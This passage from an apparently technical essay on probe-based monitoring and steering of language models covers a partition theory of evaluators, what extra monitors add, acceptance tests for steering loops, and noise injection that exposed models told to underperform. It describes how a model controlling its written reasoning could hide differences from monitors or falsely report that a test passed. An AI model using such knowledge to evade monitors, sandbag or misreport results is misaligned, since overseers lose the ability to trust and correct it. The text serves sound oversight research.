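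Entropy comes from the network's output layer, so these results don't show what a probe in the middle of the network would add. Carmichael has some evidence on this. In GPT-2, adding entropy to the controls for confidence and vector length lowered the probe's correlation with the model's errors from 0.289 to 0.211. So part of the probe's signal was entropy, but most of the correlation left after the first two controls remained.

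### The partition theory of evaluation

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes an evaluator by the inputs it cannot tell apart. These inputs form groups, and the set of groups is the evaluator's partition. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's output depends on its input only through the group the input falls in. The agent also has no memory between tests.

Mahran's worked example has 20 inputs, each a solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge reads only the final answer and asks the examinee to return something the judge cannot distinguish from the input. An examinee that also reads the reasoning can pass by returning any solution with the same final digit as the input, and its replies can be identical to those of an examinee that reads only the digit. An examinee that mistakes every 8 for a 3 must fail on one of those two digits.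 Passing therefore shows that the examinee draws at least the judge's distinctions, but not how many more it draws. By the general theorem, an examinee with a finer partition than its evaluator can imitate any coarser one exactly, if it knows what to imitate.

For probes, this means that two different readings prove that the activations differ, but different activations can also give the same reading. A reading can therefore be at its target even when q is 35.

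The claim is weaker than it seems when applied literally to a real probe. In exact arithmetic, a linear probe would almost never return the same number for two texts, so its partition would be extremely fine. The limitation appears once there is a threshold, rounding or noise, and the theory doesn't cover the degrees in between, which Mahran lists as a limitation. Different readings also don't show how the activations differ. For example, the probe that scored punctuation gave different readings for human and AI text without measuring authorship.

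The theory also explains little about the competence of language models. A model that can copy its prompt can already tell all prompts apart, so its mistakes come from how it uses those distinctions, as Mahran acknowledges.

An extra monitor adds information only if it distinguishes at least two situations that produce the same readings on all the existing monitors. A model that controls one channel, such as its written reasoning, can hide only differences that don't show up in any other channel, provided that an evaluator compares the channels and that the model's changes to the controlled channel don't affect the others. For example, suppose a log that the model can't edit records which commands ran but not their results. The model can then lie about whether a test passed without being caught, but the evaluator can use the log to catch a false claim that a test was run.

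A steering loop easily violates the second requirement, because its push enters the same residual stream that the other probes read. Extra probes on the steered activations therefore do not provide fully independent measurements.

### Acceptance tests for a finished loop

The best independent check inside the network is a second probe that the controller never uses. It should be trained on different examples and preferably read a different layer. A new random start isn't enough, since Carmichael found that probes trained on the same activations from different starts ranked tokens almost identically, with correlations typically above 0.9. To keep the steering from directly changing the second probe's reading, the operator can run the text generated under steering through an unsteered copy of the model and read the probe there.

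The loop fails this test if the controller's reading moves to its target but the second probe's reading barely changes. Suppose that on ordinary text the second reading typically falls by 0.8 when the first falls by 1. If the loop lowers the first by 2 and the second falls by only 0.3, instead of the expected 1.6, most of the improvement is probably limited to the controller's own probe. This would be another case of the gap between detecting a property and controlling it.

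The loop also needs a measure of success from outside the network, such as human labels on the text, software tests on generated code or a robot's measured position. Failure here means that the reading stays within its limits but the outcome is no better than without the loop, as when LiSeCo's probes read "not English" and the text came out in French. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad replies from 10% to 5%, the operator needs about 435 labelled replies with the loop on and another 435 with it off.

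Next, the operator deliberately disturbs the system by adding a vector to the activations or inserting a sentence that pulls the conversation toward the unwanted behaviour. Some disturbances should point in directions other than the steering vector's, since the controller can too easily cancel one along that direction. It's a bad sign if the reading oscillates, or returns to target only while the steering stays at its maximum. The most serious failure is when a disturbance clearly changes the behaviour but not the reading. In the hidden-growth example, adding 1 to q changes none of the readings, but after 50 steps q is off by another 117.

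Noise can also serve as a disturbance. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues, who told models to underperform and then added random noise to their weights. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the models' abilities. An operator can test a loop's targets in the same way. If moderate noise brings back an ability or behaviour that had seemed absent, the model still had it.

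Shifted data should cover the languages, formats and text lengths on which the loop will be used, with a separate score for each, because an average can hide a reversal. In Mason and Anand's experiments, high entropy was a sign of fabrication overall, but invented citations had lower entropy than real ones. They advise operators to recalibrate thresholds on data from their own field. A reversed reading causes wrong alarms in a monitor, but in a loop it makes the controller push the wrong way. With the earlier rule u = −0.9 p(t), a reading with the wrong sign would multiply the error by 1.8 at every step.

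To measure side effects, the operator runs the same tasks with the loop on and off and compares the results. The tasks should include ordinary questions, mathematics, long documents and harmless requests close to the forbidden ones. Lower scores, more refusals and less fluent text are the obvious signs of failure. The tests should run as long as the longest real session, and the operator should compare late steps with early ones. In the hidden-growth example, q is only 1.7 after 20 steps, so the loop would probably have passed a test that stopped there.

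The operator needs to repeat all of this after every update to the model. Pythia 1.4B lost most of an error signal during training while its predictions continued to improve, so a better model can be harder to monitor. Mahran points out that changing the prompt template, tools or sampling method also produces a different system. The operator should reuse the test texts and labels but record new activations.

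An update can also change the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold without changing the probe's AUC. Suppose readings on harmless text are normally distributed and the threshold gives 1% false alarms. If the update raises all readings, harmful and harmless, by half a standard deviation, the AUC stays the same but the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%.
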